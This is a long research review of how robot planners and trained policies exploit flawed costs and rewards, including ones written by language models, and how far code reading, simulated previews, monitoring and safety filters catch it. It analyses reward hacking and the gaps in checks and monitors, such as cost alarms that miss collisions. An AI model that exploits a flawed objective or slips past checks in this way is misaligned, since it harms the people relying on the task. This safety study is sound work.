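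Under the test for a misspecified cost, the scorer with human labels was not misspecified, because it gave a better total to the gentle search, which opened the drawer, than to the hard search, which didn't. But with the perfect scorer, the planner opened the drawer every time, so the learned score must have caused the failure. A score can rank whole episodes correctly and still mislead a planner that compares only short plans.

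### Where the fixes helped and where they failed

Bakshi and Bose tested several ways to make search safer. The table shows true returns and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
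| Straight-line weights, average of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble trains five scorers and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. It worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels, presumably because the scorers disagreed about the corner missing from their training data. It helped little on the plate task or with human labels. Scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

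At a fixed temperature, the straight-line weights that Theorem 1 supports helped on both walkers but not much on the arm. Adjusting the temperature automatically gave more even results, although the drawer still did not open when human labels were used.

The calibrated temperature was the safest fix. Someone first ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer agrees on a share $c$ of them, the method estimates the correlation between scored and true returns as

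$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

and sets the assumed error spread to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. With 75 per cent agreement, $\hat\rho$ is about 0.71 and so is the multiplier, which allows a moderate search. With 50 per cent agreement, $\hat\rho$ is zero and the planner does not search at all.

That last case accounts for the perfect record on the drawer with human labels, where the method never searched. On the drawer with synthetic labels and on the plate task, its returns of 840 and 959 were slightly below the 852 and 1,051 that the planner got with no search. The method did beat the cloned policy on Hopper, but on the arm its main benefit was limiting the harm from the planner's search.

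For the figures in the table, a computer ranked the 100 pairs by true return, which a robot in use could not do. When one author ranked them instead, the method relied on the scorer trained on that author's labels, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 with the other author's rankings, and also with the first author's after a correction for the many pairs marked as ties.

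Labelling the planner's own behaviour gave the best results on the drawer task. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on motions that the planner had produced with an early scorer. Hard search then reached 834 instead of 504, and adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

### Planners that exploit a wrong dynamics model

Researchers had already seen planners exploit errors in a learned dynamics model. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the behaviour of a simulated chemical reactor, then had an optimizer plan how to raise the production rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The reactor did not behave as the network had predicted, and its pressure went over the 300 kPa limit.

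Their fix keeps the planner close to familiar behaviour. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to remove noise from its input, in this case from records of past motion. It changes a familiar motion very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the size of the change can serve as a penalty. If $G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ a short stretch of the plan and $g$ the autoencoder, the planner maximizes

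$$G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the penalty raised the average return of a cross-entropy planner from 10,955 to 12,967, though results varied by about 3,000 from run to run. (The set-up differs from Bakshi and Bose's, so their returns aren't comparable.) A gradient-based optimizer failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. Boney and colleagues concluded that more efficient optimizers are more likely to exploit a model's errors. More recently, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling did so more than sampling alone.

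A dynamics model can also predict accurately and still control a robot badly. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. They started with a network that predicted the cart's motion well and earned a reward of 176, then searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without hurting its predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the network's accuracy on recorded data improved slightly. Good average accuracy on recorded data can therefore hide an error at the one moment that matters to a planner, much as the accuracy tests did for the drawer scorer. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often such models arise by chance.

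A larger search often helps even when the model is imperfect. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested planners that compare predicted outcomes with an image of the goal. On a block-pushing task, a larger search raised one model's success rate from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined when a larger search helps. On a similar pushing task, the planner usually failed because it had never tried a good plan, and a search four times larger raised its successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On a set of arm tasks, the same model underestimated the cost of bad plans. The larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

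The planners in the reactor and cartpole studies had a sound goal but made wrong predictions. Bakshi and Bose instead tested exact predictions with a flawed score. Better data would have corrected the forecast of the reactor's pressure, but it would not have corrected a flawed score. Planners that compare images can have both faults. When Zhang and Li ranked the final candidates for the block-pushing task by their actual outcomes, the ranking barely improved, so the distance to the goal image was itself a poor guide to which candidates were best.

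### How far this applies to costs written as code

Bakshi and Bose show that searching harder can turn a usable score into a harmful one, and their controls make this convincing for the networks they tested. The paper is a preprint, and most of its results are based on 10 or 20 runs. Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, helped Bakshi and Bose write the experiment code under their direction. The main effect persisted when they replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model and when they trained a scorer on camera images, although they checked each on only one or two tasks.

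A network has to extrapolate when it scores motions unlike those in its training data, but code does not. The drawer formula measures distance equally well everywhere, so an arm that moved into a corner would score badly. I therefore expect written costs to produce fewer strange failures of that kind and more cases in which the robot does the job but breaks the glass. Bakshi and Bose measured returns and completed tasks, but not contact forces, jerk or joint limits, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often that would happen.

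The fixes may not carry over well to costs written by language models either. Five costs from the same language model and the same menu would all omit the glass, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement. Skipping the search was safe in these experiments because the cloned policy could already open the drawer. A system like Language to Rewards has no such policy, so without search its robot would not do the task.

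Search strength also differs between the existing systems. Within each task, Bakshi and Bose found that true return stayed close to a single curve when they plotted it against

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. With 256 plans, $d$ runs from 0 for no search to 2.35 when one plan takes all the weight. Returns peaked at about 1.2 on HalfCheetah and 1.0 on Hopper. CoRAL's rule for setting the temperature keeps $d$ at or below 1.27. Predictive sampling, which Yu and colleagues used for the hand, always gives one plan all the weight. This doesn't make their system unsafe, since a better score tolerates harder search, but it leaves less protection against a bad cost.

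### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary how hard a planner searches against costs written by a language model. The closest is *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), in which language models wrote the simulator rather than the cost. In one test, a cart could collect a small reward on its left or a large one on its right, but a wall blocked the way to the large one. The models wrote their code from a sample of the cart's movements. If the sample contained no collision with the wall, the code left the wall out, passed the acceptance test and led the planner to drive the cart into the wall.

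If a fraction $r$ of test runs would hit the wall, the probability that none of $N$ runs hits it is $(1-r)^N$. A test of 100 runs therefore has a 37 per cent chance of missing an event that occurs once in 100 runs. When the sample did include collisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the two simplest tasks. The study shows that a planner can exploit an omission in machine-written code. It does not show how the damage depends on search strength, because Aguilar Martín kept each planner's settings fixed.

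A direct experiment would start with cost functions that a language model had written for ordinary commands and that engineers had not repaired. The researchers would write a reference cost in advance, with terms for unwanted contact, jerk, falls and strain at joint limits. They would then run a planner on each generated cost in an exact simulator, at several temperatures and sample counts, and record both costs. The planner would be exploiting a generated cost if searching harder lowered that cost but raised the reference cost.

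The design needs several controls:

- A planner that minimizes the reference cost directly, at the same search strengths. If it also gets worse, the horizon is probably at fault, as with Hopper.
- A motion that people consider acceptable, scored with the generated cost. If it scores better than the robot's motion, the search failed. Jia and colleagues used a check of this kind in *Search or Scoring?*
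- The same cost with the missing term added. If the harm disappears, the omission caused it.
- Costs that engineers wrote for the same commands, to show whether the language model does any worse.

The scale of a cost affects how hard MPPI searches, as does the temperature. Researchers should therefore match search strength by how the planner spreads its weight across sampled trajectories, as CoRAL does, and not by temperature alone.

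*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* describes a system that could be used for some of these experiments. Its language model gives six cost terms whole-number weights from 1 to 10, and the software divides each weight by their average to keep the total scale steady. This division has a side effect worth testing. If all six weights are 5 and the model raises the one for speed to 10, the average rises to 5.83 and the adjustable penalty on collision risk drops by 14 per cent, although the model never changed that weight. A separate large penalty on likely collisions stays fixed. Experiments with this system could show the effects of badly balanced weights, but not of a missing term.

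The experiment would need many different costs, because running one cost a thousand times reveals nothing about the next one the model writes. If one cost in 20 were harmful, a sample of ten would contain no harmful ones 60 per cent of the time. Even if 30 costs caused no problems, the harmful rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

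## What a training stage lets people catch, and what it misses

If engineers use a language model's reward to train a policy instead of to guide a run-time planner, they can test the reward many times before the robot goes to work. (The studies below all use rewards, so higher scores are better.)

During training, the policy acts in thousands of simulated episodes while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to make high-reward actions more likely. Engineers can plot learning curves, which show how the reward and anything else they record change over time. When training ends, they can watch videos of the policy, compare it with policies trained on other rewards, and reject it. Because the policy no longer changes, its behaviour is then a fair guide to what the robot will do in similar conditions.

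### How Eureka tests its rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated most of this procedure. They gave GPT-4 a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what a reward can refer to, such as fingertip positions. GPT-4 had no menu of terms to choose from. The system then worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains one policy on each reward that runs without errors.
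3. A task score, which comes with the task and is separate from the reward, rates each policy.
4. The program tells GPT-4 how the task score and each term of the best reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

The researchers ran the loop for five rounds and repeated the whole process five times, so a task could involve up to 400 candidate rewards. Judged by the task score, the winning rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

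The training statistics in step 4 can expose a badly balanced reward. In one round, GPT-4 wrote a reward for a running humanoid robot that added the exponential of its speed to the exponential of its torso height. During training, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 identified the height term as nearly unchanged, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for effort, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. CoRAL's costs had a similar imbalance between weights, but in the humanoid example the program measured the imbalance before anyone used the policy. When Ma and colleagues withheld the statistics on individual terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

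### What a person noticed by watching

The task score for the running humanoid measures only its forward speed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may not match what people want, so in a separate experiment a person watched each trained policy and told GPT-4 in ordinary words what was wrong.

GPT-4's first reward favored forward speed and penalized effort, falling, and joints at their limits. The trained robot moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, the next policy waddled like a duck with its torso very low, and the one after that hopped on one foot. The person also noticed that GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso from its fourth reward, and asked it to restore the penalty.

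Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the policy from this exchange and one of the best policy from the automatic loop. A large majority preferred the policy from the exchange, although it ran a bit slower.

The first reward already had terms for falls and joint limits, so the usual safety terms were not enough to produce a normal run. The paper does not report whether a proper run would have scored higher on that reward, so the squat jump may have been a poor gait that training settled on rather than exploitation in the strict sense. The person could reject the result without knowing the cause.

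### Flaws that the task score does not reveal

Some of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print have flaws that the loop did not correct. One is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. With $\omega$ for the object's rotation speed, the code subtracts

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)} \quad \text{whenever } \omega > 5$$

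Because of the minus sign in the exponent, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster beyond the threshold. It is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5, and nearly zero at 6. The task score, which counts the targets reached in a row, rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the loop treated the change as an improvement. The training statistics might not have revealed the flaw either, since the average penalty would be close to zero whether the object turned slowly or very fast.

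Another printed reward is for opening a drawer. By the paper's measure, its improvement over a plain success signal was about 12 times that of the experts' reward. It gives at most 1 each for bringing the gripper to the handle and closing the fingers around it, plus $e^{20q}$ for opening the drawer by $q$. That last term is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,440 at $q = 0.39$, where the task counts as done. The robot therefore forgoes more than 2,400 points at each step the drawer stays shut, which favours a fast pull, as the drawer cost did in the run-time system. The reward has no term for speed or force, and the task score depends only on whether the drawer passed the mark. Ma and colleagues do not report how hard the trained robot pulled. A training stage leaves the incentive to yank in place, but someone who watches the video can see a yank and change the reward.

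### Higher success with rougher motion

In a course project, two Stanford students trained a simulated arm with rewards written by GPT-4o. One task was to slide a puck to a target, and the other was to pick up and place an object. The students measured the arm's motion as well as its success. For each task, they compared GPT-4o's first reward with one it had refined over several rounds, as in Eureka.

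They also recorded how well total reward correlated with success across episodes. To measure rough motion, they recorded the share of steps where the command exceeded a set size and the share where it changed by more than a set amount (which they call jerk violations).

| Task and reward | Success | Correlation with success | Large commands | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide, first attempt | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
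| Slide, refined | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Slide, refined, with physics penalty | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick and place, first attempt | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Pick and place, refined | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Pick and place, refined, kept near a reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Pick and place, refined, with physics penalty | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |

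GPT-4o's first reward for the sliding task penalized the puck's distance from the target and, slightly, effort. It gave no bonus for success, so a near miss scored almost as high as a hit. Refinement fixed much of this, but abrupt changes in commands became more common. A reviewer who looked only at success and correlation would have approved the new reward without noticing the increase.

On the pick-and-place task, refinement made the motion smoother. The students then added a penalty for departing from a reference policy trained on a plain success signal. The penalty gave them their highest success rate, 93 per cent, but more than doubled jerk violations. In the videos, the arm repositioned itself faster and made larger corrections.

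A penalty on abrupt and forceful motion worked well for sliding, but it cut success on pick and place to 3 per cent, probably because grasping needs some of the movements it discouraged. The correlation of 0.99 in that row means only that the reward ranked the few successes above the many failures. Large commands also became far more common, even though the penalty applied to them. The students do not explain why.

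This is coursework on two simulated tasks and reports no repeated training runs, so the size of each change is uncertain. The jerk figures come from the commands, not from the arm's measured acceleration. The students also recorded drops and slams against the table but left those results out of their report.

### How a policy can pass review and still get worse

In the sliding example, one more measurement revealed the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two common checks give good results while a particular mistake becomes more frequent. Its rewards come from neural networks that score camera images, not from code written by a language model. The main network, Robometer, takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot has carried out the instruction.

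The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers started with a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further on Robometer's scores. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row below. A "wrong-object failure" is an attempt that opens the upper drawer further without completing the task.

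| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | up 10.2 points | up 10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true drawer position | up 13.9 points | up 1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

One common check asks whether the reward model separates successes from failures. Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, which looks good. But of the 424 failures in that test, 352 were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91.4 per cent of the time. Against the 72 attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 53.9 per cent, little better than a coin toss. The overall result is the weighted average:

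$$\tfrac{352}{424}\times 0.914 + \tfrac{72}{424}\times 0.539 \approx 0.850$$

The easy failures were so numerous that they hid the hard ones.

The other check asks whether the policy succeeds more often after training, and it did. To explain why both outcomes rose together, Luo and colleagues use a formula of the same form as the one behind MPPI's weights:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

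Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $r$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ serves as the temperature. When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both types therefore became more common, and attempts that did little became less common.

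A rough calculation comes close to the observed results. It assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that every attempt scores exactly the average for its type, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent.

The count of wrong-object failures leaves out attempts that opened both drawers, so Luo and colleagues also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer further. That share rose by 15.7 points, of which 10.9 were failures. The other 4.8 points were attempts that opened the wrong drawer but still counted as successes, and they make up almost half of the 10.2-point gain in success.

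Someone watching videos of the real arm would probably learn that wrong-object failures happen, but would have to count many trials to discover that this training had made them more common. At the 24.2 per cent failure rate after this training, ten videos would include at least one such failure about 94 per cent of the time. Ten videos of the policy before this training would include one about 58 per cent of the time.

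Code that reads the middle drawer's position directly would not confuse it with the upper drawer, so these percentages do not apply to rewards written by a language model. The weakness in the checks still applies, because a flawed reward of any kind can look accurate if most failures in a test are obvious.

### Testing for a known mistake before training

The same reasoning gives engineers a test to run before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure, and score all the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, the test predicts that training will make them more common. In these studies, the test needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

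Luo and colleagues predicted the result correctly in all nine studies they report, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did not stack the correct cube, and the researchers compared the scores for those two outcomes. They predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

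The test can catch a mistake only if someone has thought of it in advance. An attempt that broke a glass, for example, would not get its own label unless the reviewers had a category for breakage. The starting policy must also make the mistake occasionally. Eureka trains its policies from scratch, and an untrained arm that cannot open any drawer would provide no wrong-drawer attempts to score.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for their case. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, produces new images and has Robometer score those. Moving the wrong drawer then adds nothing to the score, because the drawer looks untouched. In simulation, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, those failures occurred in 10.8 per cent of trials.

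This repair removes the reward for disturbing other objects but doesn't penalize the robot for doing so. If the robot knocked over a glass, the images that Robometer scored would show the glass upright. Even with the repair, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer further rose by 4.7 points, about as much as when the reward used the true drawer position. A stricter rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

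### Approval of a weak policy may not cover a stronger one

A reviewer may also approve a reward after watching a policy that is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before language models were writing robot rewards. They designed nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained policies on these rewards, varying sources of capability such as policy size, training time and the precision of the actions.

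In one traffic test, the goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to make room, but anyone in the stopped car was stuck. Someone who tested only a small policy would have seen sensible driving.

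True reward fell with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases behaviour changed suddenly as the policies got larger. The stated and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a good correlation did not rule out exploitation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors whose results they tabulate did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

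The five-in-nine result comes from flaws built on purpose and involved no robots, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary robot reward is harmful. Bakshi and Bose later found a similar pattern when they made planners search harder. Engineers who switch to a larger policy or train for longer therefore need to repeat the review, even if the reward has not changed.

Training therefore gives people a chance to find exploitation, but they can still miss it. People stopped the squat jump because they were watching the robot, and the students found the rougher sliding because they recorded changes of command. None of these studies reports contact force, so a policy that opened the right drawer hard enough to break a glass could have passed every numerical check described here.

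## What checks remain when the cost is written just before the robot moves

Eureka trained and scored up to 400 candidate rewards for a task before anyone relied on one. A robot that plans at run time skips that stage. The language model writes a new cost for each instruction, the optimizer starts minimizing it at once, and the motion depends on where the robot and the objects are. Testing the cost written for one instruction therefore reveals little about the cost written for the next.

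Cicek and colleagues say their system, CoRAL, computes each action during the task instead of learning a fixed policy. The language model can revise the cost about once a second, the MPPI planner replans ten times a second, and a joint controller adjusts the motors a thousand times a second. The model rewrites the cost only after a set number of failed attempts, so once a second is probably an upper limit. Flipping a box took the real arm 9.2 seconds on average, or about 92 plans. At 256 rollouts per plan, the planner scored roughly 23,500 simulated motions per flip.

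Nobody could approve those motions one by one. People can still inspect the cost or a preview before the robot moves, watch the robot as it works, or restrict what any cost can make it do.

### Reading the code

Many of these costs are short enough to read. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extended Language to Rewards to more robots using Google's PaLM 2, which typically wrote 10 to 15 lines of code in two or three seconds.

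A reader who knows the robot can catch a wrong target or a lopsided weight. In one of the printed examples, the robot passes an apple from one arm to another. The code sets the apple's target height 25 cm above its starting point, then waits for the apple to be in the air, but it checks only whether the apple's height coordinate is at least 0.25 m. This works if height is measured from the tabletop, but if it is measured from the floor, an apple lying on an ordinary table already passes. To find this mistake, a reader has to know which starting point the simulator uses for height.

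Omissions are harder to see. The same code has no term for how hard the grippers squeeze, how fast the arms move or whether they hit each other, and a reader could check every line without thinking of any of these. A checklist would help, and a second language model could apply it to each new cost. But confirming that a cost has a contact term does not show that the term is strong enough. In the cup example, slowing the hand made the same penalty too weak.

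Reading the cost also requires someone who understands code. Liang and colleagues recruited 35 users who were not researchers or engineers, and told them to comment on the robot's behaviour, not its code.

### Simulating the motion first

A simulated preview shows which cost terms dominate the motion. A yanked drawer or a falling robot would be obvious on screen. The planner's own rollouts don't provide this check, because the planner scores them only by the cost. The preview has to be checked by something other than the cost, such as a person or a fixed set of tests that covers force and speed. RePLan checks only whether the simulated task succeeded, so a violent motion that reached the goal would pass.

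A preview usually uses the same dynamics model as the planner, so it has the same errors. CoRAL builds its simulated scene from 3D models of known objects and a vision model's estimates of their mass and friction. For cutting boards that weighed between 0.4 and 0.8 kg, the mass estimates were off by 0.29 kg on average. Four rounds of correction reduced the error to 0.11 kg, but they relied on observations of how the board moved, which aren't available for a preview made before the robot first touches it. A glass with no 3D model would be missing from the preview.

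The robot may also depart from the motion the person approved, because it replans from each new state. Replaying the approved trajectory exactly would avoid this, but the robot could not then respond if an object slipped. More previews would cover more of the possible motions, but even with a perfect simulator, 20 previews without a problem would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Running more previews would also take a lot of computing. Liang and colleagues gave each user a machine with 128 processor cores so that the planner could run at interactive speed.

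### Watching and correcting the robot

Liang and colleagues measured how well people can correct a robot by typing. Their users taught 78 tasks to five simulated robots: a four-legged robot, a mobile arm, two different pairs of arms, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. A user typed a request, watched the result and typed a correction, for up to seven rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 299 successful conversations. The fine-tuned model predicted several ways a conversation might continue and gave the reply from the one that reached success soonest.

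The results below are for tasks that the further training did not cover.

| | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended in success | 39.4% | 66.3% |
| Sessions that succeeded on the first instruction | 17.5% | 34.8% |
| Messages per successful session | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The paper's abstract calls the numbers in the last row corrections, but they include the first instruction. So a successful session needed about 1.4 corrections before the training and 0.9 after it.

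The middle row is a rare measurement of how often a language model's first cost gives people what they want. Even after the model had further training, this happened in only about a third of sessions. A first cost therefore often needs correcting, but the figure does not show how often one was harmful, because the other sessions include failed searches and tasks that were too hard for the robot.

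The median exchange took 56 seconds, and the user spent most of that time watching the simulation, where a mistake does no damage. The researchers also ran the code for eight tasks on hardware instead of in simulation, using a four-legged robot and a mobile arm. Success averaged 54 per cent with the original model and 75 per cent with the trained one, and successful sessions took 2.9 messages with either model.

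On hardware, a correction may come too late. In the cup example, the hand starts 25 cm from the cup and, at 1 m/s, reaches it in a quarter of a second. If a person needs half a second to notice the danger and press a stop button, the cup is already falling. At 0.3 m/s, the hand takes 0.83 seconds, which leaves the arm a third of a second to brake after the button is pressed. A typed correction can keep the mistake from happening again, but it is too slow to stop the hand at either speed, because the language model alone needs two or three seconds to write new code.

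### Monitoring the cost

A program can react faster than a person, but it needs a signal that something is wrong. Cicek and colleagues note that faulty costs in CoRAL show up as persistently high rollout costs or as a mismatch between the current subgoal and what the objects do. These are good signs that a robot is stuck or has moved to the next step too early.

Cost values do not reveal exploitation, because an optimizer that exploits a flawed cost drives its value down. In the cup example, hitting the cup costs 1.50 and going round it costs 3.35. An alarm set to go off above 3 would stop the careful motion and allow the collision.

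The response to a high cost can also add risk. In one published log, an arm kept failing to flip a box against a wall. The language model attributed the failures to a poorly balanced cost, so it increased the rewards for keeping contact with the wall and lifting the box, and allowed a slightly less exact final angle. These changes are sensible for an arm that is not making progress, but they also increase the optimizer's incentive to push and lift hard, and the planner uses the revised cost without anyone reviewing it.

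It would be better to monitor quantities that the cost omits, such as force. The robot's sensors can detect a slam, but the alarm threshold has to allow ordinary work, and CoRAL's constant-force task called for a push of about 5 newtons. Suppose a glass weighs 150 g, has a base 7 cm across and gets pushed 15 cm above the table. It starts to tip at a force of

$$F = \frac{mgr}{h} = \frac{0.15 \times 9.8 \times 0.035}{0.15} \approx 0.34 \text{ newtons}$$

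where $m$ is its mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $r$ is the radius of its base and $h$ is the height of the push. An alarm that allowed the pushing task would not notice the glass going over.

### Limits that the cost cannot override

A limit can also apply regardless of the cost. The speed term that Yu and colleagues added for their real arm was part of the cost, so other terms could outweigh it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors proposed actions and changes them when necessary, to keep the robot out of situations where it may be unable to avoid failure. A filter can stay the same from one instruction to the next, so engineers can restore part of the missing review stage by testing it before the robot is used.

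Engineers can also build the limits into the planner as hard constraints. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* for a seven-joint arm that had to carry a heavy load past an obstacle. In simulation, their cost was only the distance from the hand to its target, much like the apple cost.

Let $l(x)$ be the arm's clearance from the obstacle in state $x$, negative if the two overlap. The safety value is

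$$V(x) = \sup_{\mathbf{u}} \min_{t \ge 0} l(x_t)$$

$V$ is the smallest clearance the arm will have if it does everything it can from now on to stay clear. Suppose a hand is 30 cm from an obstacle, heading straight for it, and can only brake, at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 25 cm to stop, so $V$ is 5 cm. At 1.2 m/s it needs 36 cm, so $V$ is −6 cm, and a collision is inevitable even though the hand hasn't touched anything yet.

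With $r$ for the cost at each step, $\phi$ for the final cost and $h$ for the horizon, the planner solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} r(x_k, u_k) + \phi(x_h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l(x_k) \ge 0 \text{ for } k < h, \quad V(x_h) \ge 0$$

together with limits on the motors. The first condition keeps the arm clear of the obstacle during the plan. The second requires the plan to end in a state from which the arm can stay clear indefinitely, which deals with collisions just beyond the horizon.

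If $V$ is exact and the arm starts in a safe state, an acceptable plan always exists. After the arm executes the first part of a plan, the rest of that plan still meets the conditions. The plan's last state is safe, so some further action keeps the arm safe, and adding that action completes a new plan.

This argument does not depend on the cost, so a language model could rewrite $r$ without weakening the guarantee, provided the solver still found a plan that met the conditions. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) observes that letting a language model set a controller's parameters gives up the formal guarantees of classical MPC. Guarantees about constraints may still hold, however, if the language model can change only the cost.

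Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary constrained MPC, which lacks the second condition, and with the same MPC followed by a safety filter. They ran each simulated test from 100 starting positions and the real-arm test from 10. The table shows the share of runs without a collision.

| Test | Constrained MPC | With safety filter | With safe end condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, horizon 0.24 s | 53% | 80% | 80% |
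| Simulated, horizon 0.32 s | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| Simulated, horizon 0.60 s | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Real arm, horizon 0.60 s | 30% | 40% | 80% |

The end condition helped most when the planning horizon was shortest. The gap on the real arm looks large but is based on ten runs per method. The obstacle in those runs existed only in software, so collisions with it caused no damage.

Even the best method failed in a fifth of the runs on the real arm. Exact methods cannot handle an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, so Wang and colleagues computed $V$ with a neural network. The proof therefore does not strictly apply to the system they tested. In 72 of the method's 83 failures in simulation, the solver did not satisfy the end condition, even though the arm's state was still safe according to the learned $V$.

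Wullt, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators*, also allow for errors in the dynamics model. Their planner surrounds the predicted path with a margin that widens with speed and acceleration. They prove that the arm will respect its speed and torque limits and avoid known obstacles, as long as the model's error stays within a stated bound. They tested the method on a simulated six-joint arm. Beforehand, training a network to estimate distances to obstacles took about nine hours, and bounding the model's error took another two. Building a collision-free corridor then took five or six seconds. Their solver also needs a convex, or bowl-shaped, cost, and a cost written as code full of if-statements would rarely be convex.

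These methods prevent only the harms that their constraints describe. Wang and colleagues' obstacle constraint applies to a point on the hand, so as written it would not stop the elbow from hitting the same obstacle. It also doesn't limit how hard the hand grips or account for other objects on the table.

Limits on the robot's own body are easier to set in advance, because a joint's range and a safe top speed do not depend on the instruction. These limits guard against strain at the ends of a joint's range and against the fastest motions. CoRAL's joint controller adds another such protection by making the arm yield on contact, somewhat like a spring, which softens a blow but does not prevent it. For example, an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre presses on a tabletop with 10 newtons if the plan aims 2 cm below the surface, and with 50 newtons if it aims 10 cm below.

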